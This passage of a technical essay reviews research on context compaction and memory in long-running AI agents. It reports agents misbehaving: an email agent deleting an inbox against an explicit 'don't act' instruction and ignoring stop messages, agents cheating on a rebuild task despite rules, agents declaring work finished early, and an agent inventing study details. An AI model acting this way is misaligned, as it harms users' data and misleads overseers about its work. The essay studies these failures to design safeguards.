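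If the summary scores at least 7 out of 10, the agent switches to it and keeps the new steps word for word. Otherwise, the software uses the judge's diagnosis to repair the summary. In the example, the agent's next step would have been to continue verifying Tom, which reveals the omission.

The plan check catches a different kind of error. A coding agent had to remove calls to a function from one file and leave them in another. The summary's instruction was to remove the function everywhere, and following it broke the code. With the original context, the agent would have left the second file alone and started testing.

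Chen and colleagues tested two small models on fixing real software bugs and finding obscure facts on the web. Slipstream beat ordinary compaction in every setting, by 2.6 to 8.8 percentage points on the bugs and 1.3 to 4.6 on the web questions. On the coding task, running the two calls in parallel without the check left accuracy about the same, so the improvement came from the check.

Gains of that size are plausible even though the judge rejected only 5.4% to 8.5% of coding summaries, because a long run compacts repeatedly. At an 8% rejection rate, a run with five compactions has about a one-in-three chance of at least one rejection.

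The method suits research less well because it detects a missing fact only if the agent uses that fact within the next few steps. In the coding tests, 88% of the errors that showed up did so within three steps, but a research summary has to record that a law was rejected in round 3 in case the agent thinks of it again in round 200. The agent's next two steps wouldn't reveal whether that record is missing. A five-minute experiment could also easily take longer than writing the summary, leaving the judge with one plan and no result.

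Chen and colleagues attribute about 90% of compaction failures in their tests to omissions, whereas most of the failures Min and Chen observed followed something in the summary. The two studies used different tasks, models and ways of classifying failures. Min and Chen also kept the user's instruction in the prompt, so summarization could not remove it.

### Instructions that disappear

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Her instruction ended "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent began deleting her emails. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue says the method had worked on a small test inbox, but her real one was big enough to trigger compaction: "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction". She could not stop the agent from her phone and had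 to run to the computer. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox.

The compaction explanation comes from Yue, who was not certain of the full cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her saying she had removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find but might have missed one. Her screenshot also shows new messages telling the agent to stop, and a lost instruction doesn't explain why it kept going after she sent them.

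Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with the model gpt-oss-120b and a similar instruction. They ran 100 sessions, compacted each at 100,000 tokens, and then told the agent to continue, but did not authorise any deletion. No agent deleted anything before compaction, but agents deleted emails in 30 sessions afterwards.

Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the instruction. According to the published counts, agents deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted it and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it. When the user repeated the instruction right after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Losing the instruction clearly made violations more likely, but having it in the context didn't guarantee that the agent would follow it.

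The team then placed 15 different constraints in long conversations, and the compaction methods kept 17% of them on average. In the scenario closest to a research agent, where one user message is followed by a long series of searches, they kept only 5.4%. Constraints on how to work were the least likely to be kept. Calling a constraint important helped a little, raising the best summariser's retention in one scenario from 24% to 38%. The methods also lost most of the 126 constraints that came from real software issues, with none keeping more than 28.6%.

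More capable models also omit rules from their summaries. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy they could run but not read. Three rules barred them from copying the original, using the internet, and submitting anything derived from it. Although the compaction prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth omitted 1.93. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73.

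The agents that cheated began before the first compaction, so rules missing from their summaries can't have started the cheating. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating may instead lead agents to omit the rules, because an agent that is already breaking a rule has little incentive to restate it.

They also examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 constraints. Summaries lost 6.2% of the requirements for what to build, 35.9% of the instructions on how to work, and 36.8% of the limits on what the agent could change. An agent can often recover a lost requirement from the half-finished program, but the program doesn't show that the user wanted one folder left untouched.

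Research depends on rules of this second kind, such as "don't use final set B until the end" or "don't change the scoring code". If a summary drops the rule about set B, the agent may start choosing designs by their scores on it. The reported scores would then go up, and the designs would seem to be improving because the rule was lost.

As a remedy, Wang, Zhang and colleagues propose keeping constraints out of the summary. A small model reads each user message and copies any constraint into a separate list, which the software adds in full after every summary. In the research scenario, this list kept 95.1% of the constraints. The model chose the permitted action on 96.3% of test questions, up from 53.7%, which is close to guessing because each question had two options.

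An autoresearch agent can use a simpler version because its rules are in a file of directives, which the software can insert unchanged into every prompt. But agents still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions just after the user repeated the rule. The software can make an important rule impossible to break. Hambardzumyan and colleagues, for example, never show their agent the held-out labels.

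## What repeated rewriting does to a memory

A rule that software inserts unchanged into every prompt is as accurate in round 200 as in round 1. Most of a model-written summary can lose or change information at each compaction, because the model writes a new summary from the old one and the latest messages. If an entry has a 95% chance of surviving each rewrite, it has about a 36% chance of surviving 20 rewrites.

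How soon an agent reaches 20 rewrites depends on the software. If the rate-law agent's model rewrites its summary every round, then by round 30 the record that the straight line was rejected in round 3 has been through 27 rewrites and has a 25% chance of still being in the summary. If the software compacts the context only at 150,000 tokens, the agent rewrites its summary about once every 75 rounds and reaches 20 rewrites after about 1,500 rounds.

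### Why real summaries depart from the formula

The formula gives every entry the same chance of survival, but a model copies entries more reliably when they look important. Suppose half the entries always survive a rewrite and the other half survive with probability 0.9. The average for one rewrite is still 0.95, but after 20 rewrites the summary keeps all of the first half and 12% of the second, which is 56% of its entries instead of 36%. The best law so far would be among the entries that always survive, and a law rejected in round 3 would probably be in the other half.

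The survival rate can also change from one rewrite to the next. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) placed 20 project constraints, such as a limit of seven retries, in a simulated conversation of 88 turns and compacted it three times. On average, 91% of the constraints remained after the first compaction, 62% after the second and 46% after the third. A constant survival rate of 91% per compaction would have left 75% after three. The later two compactions lost far more constraints than the first, even though each shrank the text by a little under half and the first shrank it ninefold. The first probably removed mostly padding, leaving less of it for the later ones to cut.

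Entries can also disappear together. Saha (2026), in *Delivery, Not Storage*, gave a coding agent ten facts, such as a build-freeze code and a rollback deadline, and then had it audit 64 files in a session that was compacted repeatedly. Across two runs with 246 summaries, every summary contained either all ten facts or none. If each fact had survived independently with probability 0.95, a summary would have kept all ten about 60% of the time and lost one or two in most other cases. In the first run, the facts were gone after the first compaction. They returned when a file search happened to bring them up, survived two summaries, and were missing from the remaining 77.

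Errors in one version also affect the next. In Saha's second run, the agent lost track of which files belonged to which phase of the audit. It began working on "Phase 52: Files 203–206", although the audit had only 16 phases and 64 files. It skipped two real phases and audited finished files again. A single compaction can invent an entry, as the previous section described, and here each later summary repeated the false numbering. Saha ran each set-up once, with the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. Larger models may do better.

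The figures most applicable to research agents come from agents that analyse data. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), most models kept between 92% and 100% of the values they had computed after every rewrite of their memory. That range allows very different long-run outcomes. If each rewrite kept 92% of the values, only 19% would remain after 20 rewrites, compared with all of them at 100%.

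Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, argue that errors should grow faster than the number of compactions. They had a 1.5-billion-parameter model read a document in pieces and overwrite its summary as it went. The model could then recall between 33% and 56% of twelve facts, and it did worst when it compacted most often. This fits with losses accumulating, but the model lost about half the facts even when it compacted rarely, so much of the damage came early.

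### Lessons that get worse with practice

A model that repeatedly rewrites its memory can lose facts. It can also change what the entries mean, which makes the memory less useful even if it stays the same length. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied this second problem in agents that *consolidate*, meaning that they rewrite past episodes into general lessons.

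Their main test uses puzzles made of coloured grids. The model gets pairs of grids and must write a program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The team picked 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. The model then wrote lessons from the correct solutions and tried the same puzzles again with the lessons in its prompt.

When it wrote the lessons from all the solutions in one pass, it still solved at least 18 of the 19. When it updated the lessons after each puzzle, it solved only 10 (52.6%) after ten rounds. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but elsewhere the paper uses the same number for the accuracy, which fits the count of 10 out of 19.)

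The gap was smaller when the team repeated the experiment ten times, with 70.0% for one pass and 55.8% for updating after each puzzle. The one-pass result is well below the original 100%, possibly because the team had selected puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved by luck the first time. A wider set of 33 puzzles gives firmer evidence. Without memory, the model solved 58.5% of them in an average run, and each of them at least once in ten runs. After ten rounds of consolidation, it solved 38.5% in an average run and failed 13 of them in all ten.

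The decline also appeared on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. An agent that turned past attempts into written workflows scored 0.64 after learning from 8 examples and 0.20 after 128. The second score was no better than with no memory. Agents that kept the raw attempts did not decline in this way. One workflow led the agent to keep clicking "Next" instead of "Buy Now", and deleting it raised the success rate.

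Stronger agents with more freedom had the same trouble. The team let four models manage their own memory files while working through the grid puzzles, with permission to inspect, revise and delete anything. The table gives the share of 50 test puzzles that each one solved:

| Model | No memory | Best result | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% (step 32) | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% (step 64) | 48% |
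| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% (step 64) | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% (step 128) | 18% |

The best result is inflated because picking the highest of several scores favours lucky ones, so the drops measured from it are somewhat too large. Comparing the last column with the first avoids this problem. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each finished 10 points below their scores with no memory, GLM 5.2 finished level with its score, and Claude Sonnet 5 finished 8 points above. Each puzzle is worth 2 points, so the differences amount to four or five puzzles.

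Prompt length doesn't explain the decline. When the team padded the prompt with other puzzles to about 790,000 tokens, accuracy fell by less than 4 points. Better instructions helped. An automatic prompt optimiser raised the accuracy of one spoiled memory from 47.9% to 66.3%, and its final prompt instructed the model to treat the lessons as tentative hints and ignore them if they conflicted with its own reasoning.

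### Three ways a lesson goes wrong

Zhang, Lin and colleagues found three recurring faults in the lessons, and each has a counterpart in research.

The first problem is wrong grouping. The puzzles came from six families, each with its own rule for which shapes to change. An agent that was free to keep examples needed 568 of them before its memory covered all six families. Agents that had to write lessons after every eight examples often merged examples from different families into one lesson.

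The rate-law agent ruled out the straight line and the power law using readings at low and moderate concentrations, and the exponential using a reading at 32. When it rewrites its memory, it might combine all three rejections as "simple forms fail at high concentrations". If the instrument later turns out to be wrong above 20, only the exponential needs to be reconsidered, but the merged entry doesn't show which rejection relied on a reading above 20.

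Lessons also lose the conditions under which they apply. In a household simulation, lessons from tasks such as picking up an object and putting it somewhere misled the agent when it had to clean the object first. On a sequence of 15 science tasks, an agent that folded every task into one memory finished 203 points behind one that wrote fresh lessons for each task. An LLM judge found that overgeneralised entries built up about five times as fast in the combined memory. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "summarization drift" for history that becomes more generic with each pass. In a research summary, the drift could look like this:

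```
Rewrite 1:  exponential misses by 0.7 at C = 32 (25 °C, batch 3)
Rewrite 4:  exponential fails at high concentration
Rewrite 9:  exponential ruled out
Rewrite 15: exponential forms don't suit this kind of reaction
```

No single step looks like a serious mistake, but the last line is a claim about reactions the agent has never studied.

The third fault is overfitting to a narrow stream of examples. When the team repeatedly fed an agent puzzles from one family, it kept solving exact repeats but did badly on simple variations. An agent that tunes a small language model for 60 rounds might likewise record the lesson "a learning rate of 0.003 is best". That lesson is accurate for every experiment in the log but may be wrong as soon as the agent doubles the model's width, and nothing in those 60 rounds would have revealed this.

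### Letting agents keep the original episodes

The team also tested whether an agent would do better if it didn't have to consolidate. The agent had one store for raw episodes (puzzles with their solutions) and another for lessons. In forced mode, it had to turn every new batch into lessons and couldn't keep any episodes. In free mode, it could keep an episode, delete an entry or write a lesson. In another mode, it could only keep and delete episodes.

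When free to choose what to store, agents filled the episode store to its limit of 50 or 100 and wrote few lessons. Nearly all the benefit came from the episodes. Agents with only lessons did no better than agents with no memory, and agents without lessons did at least as well as those in free mode. With raw solutions in its prompt, GPT-5.4 solved 76.6% of puzzles over ten runs, compared with 38.6% with no memory.

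The paper's abstract also reports that free agents were twice as accurate as forced ones, but the repeated runs don't show a consistent advantage. After 400 steps, free mode scored 49.0% and forced mode 43.2% when agents updated their memory after every puzzle. Free mode scored lower with eight puzzles per update (39.8% against 47.8%) and with 32 (55.4% against 59.0%). The experiment is therefore good evidence for keeping episodes, but weak evidence that a model can judge when to consolidate them.

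### How far this applies to research

These lessons carry over from one task to another, while a research summary covers a single investigation. A finding such as "The exponential misses by 0.7 at C = 32" doesn't need to be generalised, and the agent can check it against a log. The puzzle tests also give raw episodes an unusual advantage, because a working program for one puzzle is often close to the answer for the next, while the log of an old experiment is rarely that close to the next result.

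Research summaries do contain generalisations, though, such as which kinds of change tend to help, and the puzzle results are relevant to those. The fact-loss experiments are a better guide for measurements and rules, because each concerns one continuing project. None of these experiments followed a scientific investigation through hundreds of rounds, so the size of the effect in such an investigation is unknown.

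### Adding and deleting instead of rewriting

If rewriting does the damage, the obvious remedy is to stop the model from changing old entries. Zhang, Lin and colleagues tried several restrictions, with GPT-5.4 updating its lessons after every puzzle for 400 steps:

| What the model could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite the lessons freely | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
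| Add and delete lessons | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Use the raw solutions, with no lessons | 76.6% |

They conclude that rewriting in place is the most damaging single step, but the table doesn't quite support that. Forbidding rewrites recovered only 6.8 of the 33.4 points between the first row and the last. Hiding the old lessons recovered another 20, which suggests that at this pace old errors do more damage by influencing new lessons. But the version that hid the old lessons could not spot duplicates, and in a related test it accumulated almost five times as many entries and exceeded the context window.

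Limiting memory updates to adding and deleting entries is more practical. This beat free rewriting by 11 to 24 points in all four test conditions, which combined forced or free mode with one or eight puzzles per update. Adding alone beat free rewriting by 7 to 18 points. A research agent that deletes entries would have to exempt its rejected laws.

The case for small edits goes back to *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), usually called ACE. The paper describes an agent that rewrote all its notes after each of AppWorld's everyday-app tasks. At step 60 the notes held 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. After the next rewrite they held 122 tokens and accuracy was 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved with no notes. The paper calls this "context collapse". It is a single case, but it illustrates how poorly an average survival rate predicts the result of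 the next rewrite.

In ACE, one model call attempts the task, a second draws lessons from the attempt, and a third writes a few new bullet points. Ordinary software then adds these to the list and removes near-duplicates. Each bullet has an identifier and counts of how often it helped or did harm, so the software can update one entry without touching the others. The agent completed 76.2% of AppWorld's standard test tasks with these small edits and 67.3% when the model regenerated the notes each time.

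Updating a memory through small edits doesn't ensure that its content is correct. On a task of labelling financial documents, ACE scored 67.3% when it had no correct answers to learn from, while the model with no memory scored 70.7%. Zhang, Lin and colleagues ran ACE and six other memory systems for 400 steps. With GPT-5.4-mini on AppWorld, ACE fell 50 points from its best result, the largest drop of the seven, but with Claude Sonnet 5 it fell only 10.

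Keeping a separate list outside the summary works for facts as well as constraints. In Saha's second run, the software put the ten facts back into the prompt after every compaction. The agent therefore had them after all 138 compactions, although 85 of the summaries had dropped them. The phase list was not restored this way, which is why it could drift so far.

A list that only grows will eventually contain outdated entries. If the rate-law agent records V = 9.2 in round 12 and V = 10.0 in round 30, it needs to know which value is current. *Memory of Memory* (Qin, 2026) keeps both values but marks one as current, and records whether each new observation supports, replaces or disputes the old value. Using these marks to filter what the model read cut the share of outdated answers from 19.4% to 10.9% on questions about information that had changed. Because replaced values are kept, the agent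 can also return to one if its replacement proves wrong.

The other difficulty is length. *FlexA-Mem* (2026) describes a memory made up of notes, each of which covers one stretch of work in at most 80 words and is never revised. When the list gets too long, a model merges up to four neighbouring notes in the prompt, starting with the oldest, while the original text stays in storage.

### Rebuilding the summary from the record

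Software can also discard the old summary and have the model write a new one from the original evidence. *MemForest* (2026) sets out the two approaches as formulas, which in simpler notation are:

editing: new summary = Update(old summary, new evidence)

rebuilding: new summary = Summarize(all evidence so far)

When the summary is rebuilt from the unaltered record each time, every entry has gone through the model only once. If that pass keeps 95% of entries, the summary at round 200 is as complete as the one at round 10. A wrong entry reappears in the next version only if the model repeats the mistake. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives another reason to keep the record. If a summary turns out to lack a field that matters, the software can rebuild it with that field, whereas a model working from the old summary could only guess.

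The best evidence for rebuilding comes from comparing one pass with gradual updates. Besides the 14-point gap in the repeated puzzle experiment, Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that scores on household tasks were 17 to 38 points lower with gradual updates than with one pass over the same episodes.

Rebuilding also has limits, since in the *MemForest* measurements a single summary kept at least 95% of facts only up to about 16 inputs. A longer run could summarise in layers. For example, an agent could summarise 200 rounds in 13 groups of up to 16, then combine the 13 summaries into one. Each fact would then be summarised twice, so if each pass kept 95% of facts, about 90% would remain.

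Rebuilding the rate-law agent's summary every round would take as much reading as sending the full transcript. Rebuilding it only at rounds 10, 20 and 30 would take about 120,000 tokens of reading in total. Software can rebuild the measurements, scores and list of rejected laws directly from the log, without using a model or losing any information.

### Choosing when to consolidate

When a memory is rewritten less often, there are fewer chances to lose information. In the forced mode of the puzzle experiment, accuracy rose from 43.2% with one puzzle per update to 59.0% with 32, still well below the result with raw solutions. Larger batches also let the model see which puzzles belonged together.

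Rewriting at every step is expensive too. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, agents that did this wrote 2.3 to 3.5 times as many tokens as agents without compaction and cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much. Some kept rechecking values still in their memory. With GPT-5.5, 42% of runs on one benchmark made at least 100 calls, while none did without compaction.

The content of a batch matters as well as its size. On the household tasks, lessons were better when the model consolidated one type of task at a time, and they deteriorated faster when batches were mixed. A sensible time for the rate-law agent to consolidate would be when it has finished testing one law, since the batch then contains all the evidence on that law and little about any other.

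## Keeping the full record outside the prompt

However well an agent times its rewrites, its summary will leave out something the agent needs in a later round. Many systems therefore keep a short summary in the prompt and a full record in files or a database, which the agent consults only when it needs something missing from the summary.

### From a scoreboard row to a stored run

Suppose the rate-law agent's scoreboard includes this entry for the exponential curve:

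```
Form:       r = V·(1 - e^(-C/K)), with V = 8.7, K = 2.5
Status:     rejected in round 16, misses by 0.7 at C = 32
Reopen if:  readings above C = 20 prove unreliable
Record:     runs/016/
```

In round 40, the agent checks its instrument against a reference solution and finds that it reads 0.1 too high at concentrations above 20. This meets the condition for reopening the rejection, so the agent lists the contents of `runs/016/`, which holds the readings, fitting code, log and transcript from round 16. It opens only the readings, which are 12 lines totalling about 150 tokens, and lowers the one reading taken above a concentration of 20 from 9.4 to 9.3.

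The agent then runs the stored fitting code again. One small change among 12 readings barely moves the curve, which now misses by about 0.6, still three times the instrument's usual error of 0.2. The agent therefore still rejects the exponential and adds the check to the entry. If the instrument had read 0.6 too high, the same steps would have led the agent to reconsider the exponential. The agent needed a few hundred tokens of old material, while the transcript of the 39 earlier rounds would have taken 78,000.

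### What four research systems keep

Real systems divide their material between the prompt and storage in different ways. *Deep Researcher Agent* (Zhang, 2026) describes software that runs machine-learning experiments around the clock. *Camyla* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the Camyla system, which designs models that outline organs and lesions in medical scans. *Improving Coherence and Persistence in Agentic AI for System Optimization* (Karimi, Noorbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) introduces Engram, which works on algorithms that run computer systems. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes the Kosmos system, which the company Edison Scientific made to find patterns in scientific datasets.

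| System | In the prompt | Stored outside | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Researcher Agent | Fixed brief and short log | Code and training logs | Oldest key results and decisions, from the log |
| Camyla | History of the current proposal, digest of earlier ones | Code, scores and event traces | Raw logs, from later prompts |
| Engram | The task, plus whatever the agent looks up | Digest of findings; archive of code, scores and logs | The previous agent's conversation |
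| Kosmos | Information retrieved from a "world model" | World model, analysis notebooks, papers | No deletion rule described |

Deep Researcher Agent has the smallest memory, at most 5,000 characters however long it runs. A person writes a brief of up to 3,000 characters stating the goal, constraints and success criteria, and the agent can't change it. The agent keeps a log of key results and its 15 most recent decisions. When the key results exceed 1,200 characters, the software removes the oldest one.

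The rule removes the oldest entries first, although Zhang describes it as keeping the best results. The paper's sample entry, which gives a model, a learning rate and an accuracy of 77.9%, takes about 55 characters, so there is room for about 20 like it. Adding another removes the first, which is probably the baseline or an early breakthrough, even if it is still the best result. Failed experiments disappear sooner because they appear only among the decisions. At the reported pace of 120 cycles in 30 days, the decision log covers less than four days if each cycle adds one decision. The agent can read files, but Zhang describes no index that would lead it to an old experiment. A person can at least protect the baseline by writing it into the brief.

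The agents ran more than 500 cycles on four projects and improved the main measure on one of them by 52%. Most of that gain came in the first 50 of more than 200 experiments. Zhang did not compare this memory with any other, so it is unknown whether a longer one would have led to a larger gain.

Camyla summarises at three levels. After each trial, a model writes two or three sentences on what changed and why the score moved. The trials of one research proposal form a cycle, and the cycle's history lists each trial's status, scores, summary and diagnosis. When the cycle ends, a model condenses this history and merges it into a project-wide digest, which can degrade as it is repeatedly rewritten.

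A score can mislead without the code that produced it, as one of Camyla's projects shows. The proposal was to adapt the resolution to each part of an eye image, but the coding agent used a fixed grid instead and scored 61%. A later trial that implemented the idea properly scored 80%. An entry stating that adaptive resolution had scored 61% would have recorded an untested idea as a failure. After a disappointing trial, Camyla therefore has a model compare the proposal with the code.

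Over two full runs, Camyla beat the best of 14 existing models on 22 and 18 of 31 datasets. Gao and colleagues tested the memory separately on five datasets by replacing it with raw logs. Wins fell from four to two, and the average improvement fell from 1.85 points to 0.47. The improvement on one set of lung scans fell from 18.58 points to 8.35, which alone would lower the five-dataset average by 2.05 points. The average fell by only 1.38, so Camyla must have done slightly better on average on the other four datasets with the raw logs.

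Engram hands the work to a new agent instead of shortening the old one's history. Each agent explores until it decides it has finished, then saves its code, scores and logs in an Archive. It also adds a summary to a Research Digest, covering what it tried, what it learned, what failed and what to try next. The next agent starts with an empty context and reads the Archive and the Digest through tools.

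The main test was to copy a dataset from one cloud region to several others as cheaply as possible. The best human design cost $626. In one run, Engram had a design that cost $772 when an agent instead wrote the problem as a formal optimisation. The cost rose to $1,104, and a follow-up attempt failed to improve it. The next agent reduced the number of links that the optimisation had to consider, and the cost fell to $644. *Enabling Long-Horizon Systems Research*, a later account of the project, attributes this improvement to the Digest, which recorded the first agent's reason for trying the approach as well as the bad score.

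Karimi and colleagues also ran simpler versions on this task:

| Version | Average best cost |
|---|---|
| One agent | $902 |
| One agent that summarises its older context | $765 |
| A series of agents that pass on only the best code | $700 |
| Full Engram | $662 |

Fresh contexts and the inherited code account for $202 of the $240 difference between the first and last rows, and the shared memory accounts for the other $38. Removing either the Digest or the Archive made the results modestly worse, and removing the Digest did more harm. The survey *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) concludes that distilled reasoning helps later agents more than raw material does. That may not hold in a laboratory, where old readings can turn out to be faulty and a lost measurement may be hard to repeat. In this experiment, a program calculates the cost of any design, so an agent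 can recover a lost score by running the design again.

Kosmos runs for up to 12 hours. In each cycle it gives up to ten tasks to agents that analyse data or search the literature, and adds summaries of their results to its structured world model. It then queries the world model to choose the next tasks. An average run involves about 200 agent tasks, 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. Mitchener and colleagues measured the accuracy of the final reports, but not how much the world model contributed to it.

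Edison has since put the world model into an agent that works by writing code. *How We Built Kosmos* (White, Skarlinski and colleagues, 2026) explains that this agent can send tasks to helpers on separate virtual computers with a shared file system. Users can also give feedback while it works, which the original did not allow. The paper gives no accuracy figures for the new version.

### Anthropic's progress files

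A much simpler system can do the same job with a few text files. Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026) describes one for scientific software:

| File or record | What it holds |
|---|---|
| `CLAUDE.md` | The deliverables, background and rules, including what to read first; it stays in the prompt |
| `CHANGELOG.md` | Current status, finished tasks, failed approaches with reasons, accuracy at key points, known limitations |
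| Git history | A snapshot of the code after every meaningful piece of work |
| Test oracle | A reference program, test suite or numerical target for measuring progress |
| `STEERING.md` | New instructions from people, which software can insert while the agent works |

With files like these, Claude Opus 4.6 built a program that predicts the pattern of the cosmic microwave background. The work took a few days and several restarts, and the program's results came within 1% of those from CLASS, an established program. This single demonstration had no comparison run, so it can't show how much the files helped.

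An earlier Anthropic design dealt with agents that saw some progress and wrongly declared the whole project finished. According to *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, the first session creates three files. `init.sh` starts the software and runs basic tests, `claude-progress.txt` logs what agents have done, and `feature_list.json` lists the requirements, often more than 200. The training provider JR Academy adds that later agents may change only the field that shows whether a requirement passes. The list is in JSON, a strict data format, because Anthropic found that the model was less likely to overwrite JSON files than Markdown files.

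Newer models need less of this structure. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as its context filled, and that compaction did not fix this. The software instead cleared the context and gave a new agent a handoff document with the current state and next steps. Opus 4.5 mostly did not stop early, so Anthropic went back to one continuous session with compaction. It still had its agents communicate through files. Before each stage, the coding agent and the testing agent agreed on a written contract defining "done", which for one stage had 27 criteria.

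### How a lookup fails

A stored result is useful only if the agent looks for it, finds it and reads it correctly. *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) reports such failures in an agent that assesses whether a power grid can take a new connection. The agent's memory stores every completed study, and the agent can search it by location, network, keyword or maximum capacity.

When asked a follow-up question, the agent sometimes invented details of a study instead of retrieving the stored results, even though it had access to them. A research agent is even less likely to search for a rejected law that its summary no longer lists.

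A search can also miss relevant entries. Biochemists call the saturating law in the running example the Michaelis–Menten equation. If the record uses only "saturating law", a keyword search for "Michaelis–Menten" returns nothing, and the agent may conclude that nobody has tested the law.

Misreading an old result can be worse than not finding it. Grid-Mind's agent presented simulations from earlier in the same conversation as "historical studies", as if they were independent confirmation. In the earlier calculation with two rate laws, a reading of 4.8 at a concentration of 2 raised the weight of the wrong exponential law from 0.5 to 0.62. If the agent then finds the same reading in a log and again in an old summary, and counts it as new each time, the weight rises to 0.73 and then 0.82 without any new measurement.

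To address these failures, Shamseldein attached a note to retrieved entries stating that they came from earlier simulations in the current session. The paper doesn't report how often these failures occurred or test the note separately. It does test two safeguards against invented numbers, but on eight questions about capacity, neither of the two models invented any, with or without the safeguards.

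### What the index must contain

To prevent these failures, the prompt needs an index that covers every hypothesis the agent has tested, including the failures. A full entry for the saturating law might look like this:

```
Law:        saturating, also Michaelis-Menten: r = V·C/(K + C)
Status:     leading; within 0.2 of all readings, C from 0.5 to 32, 25 °C
Evidence:   readings 1-12 (run 016), readings 13-20 (run 022)
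Copies:     round-30 summary uses readings 1-20, no new data
Reopen if:  readings above C = 20 prove unreliable
Files:      runs/016/, runs/022/, fitting code at snapshot a41f
```

The formula and the alternative name give a search more ways to find an entry. The numbered readings matter most for avoiding double counting, because two entries that both cite readings 1–12 clearly rest on the same evidence. Grid-Mind's records have a timestamp but no session number, so the model has to rely on the general warning. With a session number or numbered readings, software could detect the overlap itself.

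An entry of this length takes about 150 tokens, so 200 hypotheses would take 30,000. The prompt could instead contain only the name, status and file path, at perhaps 30 tokens per hypothesis, with the other fields kept in a file. That would take 6,000 tokens, and the agent would still know that the full entries exist.

The index also has to stay accurate. In *AutoSci*, Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a research system that checks entries before saving them. Each idea and experiment has its own page with a fixed set of states. For example, an idea moves from "proposed" to "testing" and ends as "tested", "validated" or "failed". Software checks the fields and makes sure links run both ways, so the agent can get from a withdrawn experiment to the ideas that relied on it. A separate model checks the evidence, and the system quarantines any blocked entry. The state of the project is then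 readable without the chat history.

### Deleting by structure instead of summarising

Even with a good record outside it, the prompt fills up as the agent works, and the software has to remove something. Structured eviction deletes selected material and, unlike compaction, leaves the rest word for word. *Beyond Compaction* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) presents one such method, Context Window Lifecycle.

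The agent divides its work into labelled episodes as it goes. In an exploration episode it gathers information, for example by reading files. In an action episode it changes something, such as the code, and names the explorations that the change relies on. When the context exceeds its budget, ordinary software deletes material from the oldest finished action, because the changed files still exist. It deletes material from explorations only when no finished actions are left, and it keeps any exploration that an unfinished action relies on. It never deletes the user's messages. No model rewrites anything, so the process can't introduce a false statement.

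With GPT-5.4 and a budget of 80,000 tokens, one continuous session worked through 89 terminal tasks totalling 80 million tokens. It succeeded on 68.3% of them, compared with 68.4% when each task had a fresh session, and the differences on three other benchmarks were at most 3 points. The 89 tasks were independent, so an agent that forgot each one after finishing it should have done just as well. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the method preserves what later work needs, though it is good evidence that leftover material did no harm.

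Semenov and Dorofeev's comparison with compaction is more relevant but much smaller, with one run of each method on three software projects. Eviction cost 23% less than compaction. On the Linux kernel, where the second task built on the first, the summary described what the agent had made but left out the details of its data structures. The agent with compaction had to explore the code again to recover them, while the agent with eviction still had them. Both agents completed that task but struggled with the fourth, where the agent with eviction got stuck in a loop until a person helped.

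Tighter token budgets also led the agent to reread files it had already examined. At about 50,000 tokens, this made tasks take up to twice as long as with budgets above 120,000, though costs were up to two-thirds lower and accuracy was similar.

A research agent can't always get a deleted result back. An experiment runs code, so the agent could easily label it an action, and its output would then be among the first things deleted. The software should save and index each result before deleting anything. A summary is still useful alongside eviction because one line can cover what twenty deleted episodes established.

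### People who check the findings

A person who wants to check an agent's finding needs the record as much as the agent does. A Kosmos report has three or four discoveries with about 25 claims each. Each claim links to a paper or an analysis notebook, so a reader can find its source without searching through 200 agent tasks.

Mitchener and colleagues asked scientists to judge 102 statements from three reports. The scientists did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited, and had to repeat the analysis or search the literature themselves. They found 79.4% of the statements accurate:

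| Type of statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% |
| Literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining sources | 57.9% |

The last figure is uncertain because the percentages imply only 19 statements of that type. But Mitchener and colleagues also observed that Kosmos tends to confuse statistical significance with scientific importance, and a link to a correct calculation doesn't prevent that mistake.

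In one study, Kosmos examined chemical changes in the brains of cooled mice and concluded that the cells were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. It also ruled out the possibility that the cells were making new ones. The team pointed out that testing this possibility would require measuring how fast the amounts were changing, but the data gave only the amounts present. The data therefore did not securely support the second conclusion, and a reader who saw only the conclusion could not have known this.

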